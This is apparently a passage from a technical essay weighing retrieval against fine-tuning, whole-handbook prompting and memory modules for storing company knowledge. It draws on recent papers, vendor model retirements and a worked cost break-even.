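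Houliston and colleagues trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person, or 7.8 per fact. In earlier experiments, the practical figure was 2 bits per parameter, which gives a minimum of about 3.9 parameters per fact. To recall 95% of the facts, the models needed about 8.1 additional parameters for each additional fact.

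They also prove that a model with a database doesn't need more parameters as the number of people grows. They construct a transformer with at most eight layers that identifies the attribute in a question, copies the name into a lookup command and copies the returned value into the answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values. When they trained small models to use a database, the number of parameters the models needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, the models memorised them instead of learning to look them up.

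The assumptions limit how far the two theorems apply to real systems. The lower bound assumes a model must be able to learn any combination of values, however unlikely. Real facts are related, and the team found that models needed fewer parameters when members of a family shared birthplaces and addresses. The bound for lookups assumes that questions follow fixed templates and that the database always returns the right value. A shop assistant who types "wants her money back" doesn't follow a template, and a real search sometimes fails, especially in a large collection, so search can still limit a system that uses lookups even though storage doesn't.

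Most companies are far from the storage limit, because a handbook takes up a tiny fraction of what a model can hold. The training process becomes a problem long before the model is full. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests a method that updates a model's weights without changing the file the model ships in. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned 4,130 of 10,000 invented facts in 3.3 hours on one consumer graphics card. The paper attributes the shortfall to the training process, not to lack of room. Two runs with identical settings also differed by 6.4 points in recall, which makes each update harder to test.

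The theorem paper also gives more practical evidence about how memorising facts affects a model's other abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 to 50,000 facts, until each recalled at least 95%. The more facts a model memorised, the worse it became at choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. Small models declined most, but larger ones also declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that instead learned to look facts up in the database kept almost all of their ability, and they learned the lookup format in fewer than 20 training steps. However, the study used ordinary fine-tuning, and a method such as self-distillation might have protected the older abilities better.

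The bound is a mathematical result, so no training method will overturn it. The argument that it gives companies a reason to use retrieval is less certain. That argument is strong for a collection the size of the web but weak for one the size of a handbook.

### Does retrieval help with text the model has already seen?

Retrieval can help a language model even when it searches text the model was trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then let them search either their training text or unseen text from the same source. For models with at least 728 million parameters, searching the training text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from searching unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest for models with little training and mostly shrank towards zero as training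 increased.

This is good evidence that pretraining on a text once doesn't replace having it in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its handbook would repeat and rephrase the text many times.

The team also fitted a formula to the gain from retrieval, *G*, which is the amount by which it lowers the model's loss on the right answer:

$$G=\frac{C\,\log(1+\eta\,r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

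Here *n* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *r* is the size of the searchable collection in billions of tokens, and *s* is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. The other letters are constants fitted for each benchmark. Smaller models gain more from retrieval if δ is positive, and models with less training per parameter gain more if ζ is positive. Because of the logarithm, each added token helps less as the collection grows. In the median case, a collection with one token per model parameter already gave 91% of the largest gain.

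Both constants were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks, which suggests that retrieval becomes less useful as models grow. But when the team fitted the same formula to the share of wrong answers on six multiple-choice benchmarks, both constants were negative on all six, meaning that larger and better-trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. Both results can be true because retrieval may greatly raise the probability a small model assigns to the right answer while a wrong answer remains more probable.

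This paper therefore supports both the view that bigger models will make retrieval unnecessary and the view that they won't. Accuracy is the better guide for someone who needs right answers, but exact-match accuracy barely varied on the two sets of short factual questions, so the evidence there is only about probabilities. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the search used a single simple pipeline. None of the questions concerned private documents, where a passage is either in the collection or not and the 91% figure means little.

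### Replacement

A fine-tuned copy of a vendor's model stops being available when the vendor retires the original. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4o on its handbook has to fine-tune another model, while one that retrieves from an index can keep the index, switch to GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement, and retest its prompts.

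Fine-tuning is becoming harder to buy. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. In 2025 it was still recommending fine-tuning to companies as "the tailored option", according to Tessl, a software company. Microsoft, which also hosts GPT-4o, will keep deployments running until 31 March 2027.

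One good reply is that an index depends on a model too. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so if a vendor retires the embedding model, the company has to embed every chunk again. In 2026 OpenAI had to correct its *Deprecation notice* to say that text-embedding-3-small, a popular embedding model, was not being retired. Embedding a handbook again takes minutes, but a large collection takes much more computing. Singh and colleagues estimate that embedding 20 billion tokens took about a quarter as much computing as pretraining their 3-billion-parameter model.

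The second reply is that a company can fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the file for as long as it likes. It can also keep its training text and use it to train a successor. This fully answers the claim for a company content to stay with one model. But models have improved quickly enough that most companies will want newer ones, and they have to pay for training and testing each time they switch. The claim depends on vendors' policies and the pace of progress, and would weaken if either changed.

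### Cost: a worked break-even

Suppose the handbook has 100 sections totaling 100,000 tokens, about 250 pages, and that retrieval adds five 800-token chunks to the prompt for each question. The prices below are OpenAI's from autumn 2026, per million tokens. GPT-6 Luna is a cheap model, and GPT-6 Sol is a mid-priced one that now has a successor, GPT-6.2 Sol.

| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
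| Input | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| Output | $10.00 | $0.50 |

The five chunks add 4,000 input tokens, which cost $0.008 per question with Sol and $0.0004 with Luna. A fine-tuned model saves this money, but the company has to pay for each new edition. Lin and colleagues generated more than 600,000 words of training text per article. At that rate, 100 sections need about 60 million words, or 80 million tokens. Luna would write them for $40, or for $24 with the discount that OpenAI offers to customers who can wait up to eight hours. Assume also that one person spends a day checking the new model, at $400. If *F* is the cost of an edition, *M* the cost of looking after the search system over the same period, *E* the number of extra tokens per question and *p* their price, the two methods cost the same after

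$$Q^{*}=\frac{F-M}{E\,p}$$

questions. With *F* = $440 and no upkeep for the search, fine-tuning pays for itself after 55,000 questions at Sol's price and 1.1 million at Luna's. If staff ask 1,000 questions a day, that is about eight weeks or three years. A handbook that changes every month would favour retrieval at either price, while one that stays the same for a year would favour fine-tuning at Sol's.

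The calculation leaves out the computing time for training, and including it would favour retrieval. The Sol and Luna prices are only stand-ins, because the company would probably fine-tune an open model and pay a host to run it.

Searching also needs upkeep. Someone has to remove old editions, fix badly read tables and look into complaints. If that takes one day per edition, *M* is $400 and the break-even falls to 5,000 questions with Sol and 100,000 with Luna. If it takes longer than checking a new model does, fine-tuning is cheaper from the first question. Staff time matters far more than token prices here, and neither method has an obvious advantage. OpenAI's guide similarly says that retrieval means tuning the search as well as the model, while fine-tuning means rerunning the training and maintaining the data.

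Mistakes matter more than either. In the guide's example of a customer service system, each case the system solves saves $20. A failure usually costs $40, but one failure in twenty loses a customer worth $1,000, so the average failure costs $88. Turning a failure into a success is therefore worth $108, and one percentage point of accuracy is worth $1.08 per case, which is 135 times the price of the passages at Sol's rate. For a system like this, whichever method makes fewer errors is almost certainly cheaper, so the claim about cost depends mostly on their error rates.

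#### Putting the whole handbook in the prompt

For a collection this small, the company could also put the entire handbook in every prompt and drop both the search and the training. With caching, 100,000 tokens cost $0.02 per question with Sol and $0.001 with Luna, apart from an occasional charge for refilling the cache. At 30,000 questions a month, this costs $360 more than retrieval with Sol and $18 more with Luna. Either amount is less than the cost of one day of an employee's time, so the company comes out ahead if it saves even a day of search maintenance each month.

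Putting the whole collection in the prompt keeps most of retrieval's advantages. Edits take effect with the next prompt, deletion is complete, and users can check the section the model cites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, but input prices double for prompts over 272,000. OpenAI's guide also warns that models can miss information in very long prompts and advises testing at several lengths. Within these limits, a small, stable collection is the strongest case against running a search system, but it isn't a case for fine-tuning.

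### Questions about the whole collection

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage, such as "How have our refund rules become stricter over the years?" A search that returns five chunks gives the model a poor sample of the relevant text. A model trained on all editions of the rules might do better. So might a memory module, a trained component that reads stored documents for the model without changing the model's weights.

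*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model vectors in place of retrieved text. An embedding model turns each document into a vector once. For every question, a module with 194 million parameters reads all the document vectors and writes 16 new ones, called "memory tokens", into the prompt of an unchanged Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model judges whether claims about a knowledge base are true. As the number of facts combined in a claim rose from one to four, accuracy with 50 retrieved passages fell from 78.7% to 51.8%, about what guessing would give. Memorilla's accuracy stayed between 80% and 89%.

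On questions about long stories, Memorilla did better than retrieval on "why" and "how" questions. It did worse on "who" and "which" questions, where the answer is a name that a search can find word for word. On biomedical abstracts, it scored 59%, against 67% to 69% for the strongest alternatives. That collection had only four abstracts, so there was little to gain from compressing it.

Part of Memorilla's lead probably comes from how it was trained. Fallahpour and colleagues trained the module on the training questions of all eight benchmarks, while the retrieval system's reader had no such training. Memorilla also beat the same reader with every document in its prompt, which suggests that Memorilla had learned how to answer these tests as well as how to remember. A fairer test would train the retrieval system's reader on the same questions.

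Memorilla is closer to an index than to fine-tuning. The operator changes a document by computing one new vector and deletes a document by removing one. A program could apply permissions by leaving out some vectors. Memorilla loses only the sources, because nobody can read the 16 tokens. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) describes a different kind of module, which users steer with plain instructions about which facts to store, which format to use and what to refuse. Over ten updates, it followed such instructions better than retrieval did. If modules like these keep improving, they could replace the search for passages without putting any facts in the weights, and most of the argument against fine-tuning would then also support using them.

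### Offline and very fast use

A handheld warehouse scanner without a connection may still be able to use retrieval if the index is stored on the device. Singh and colleagues estimate that an index of 20 billion tokens needs about 4 gigabytes for its vectors and up to 80 for the text. The handbook is 200,000 times smaller and would fit on almost any device.

Speed is the better reason to store facts in the model's weights. In the same paper, a typical question has 128 tokens, and the retrieved passages can fill a window of 4,096, so the model may have to read about 32 times as much text before it answers. It also has to wait for the search. Houliston and colleagues acknowledge that memorised facts have this advantage because they need no lookup. Fine-tuning could well be the better choice for a small model that has to name the right shelf code in a fraction of a second, from a list that rarely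 changes and with a barcode to catch mistakes.
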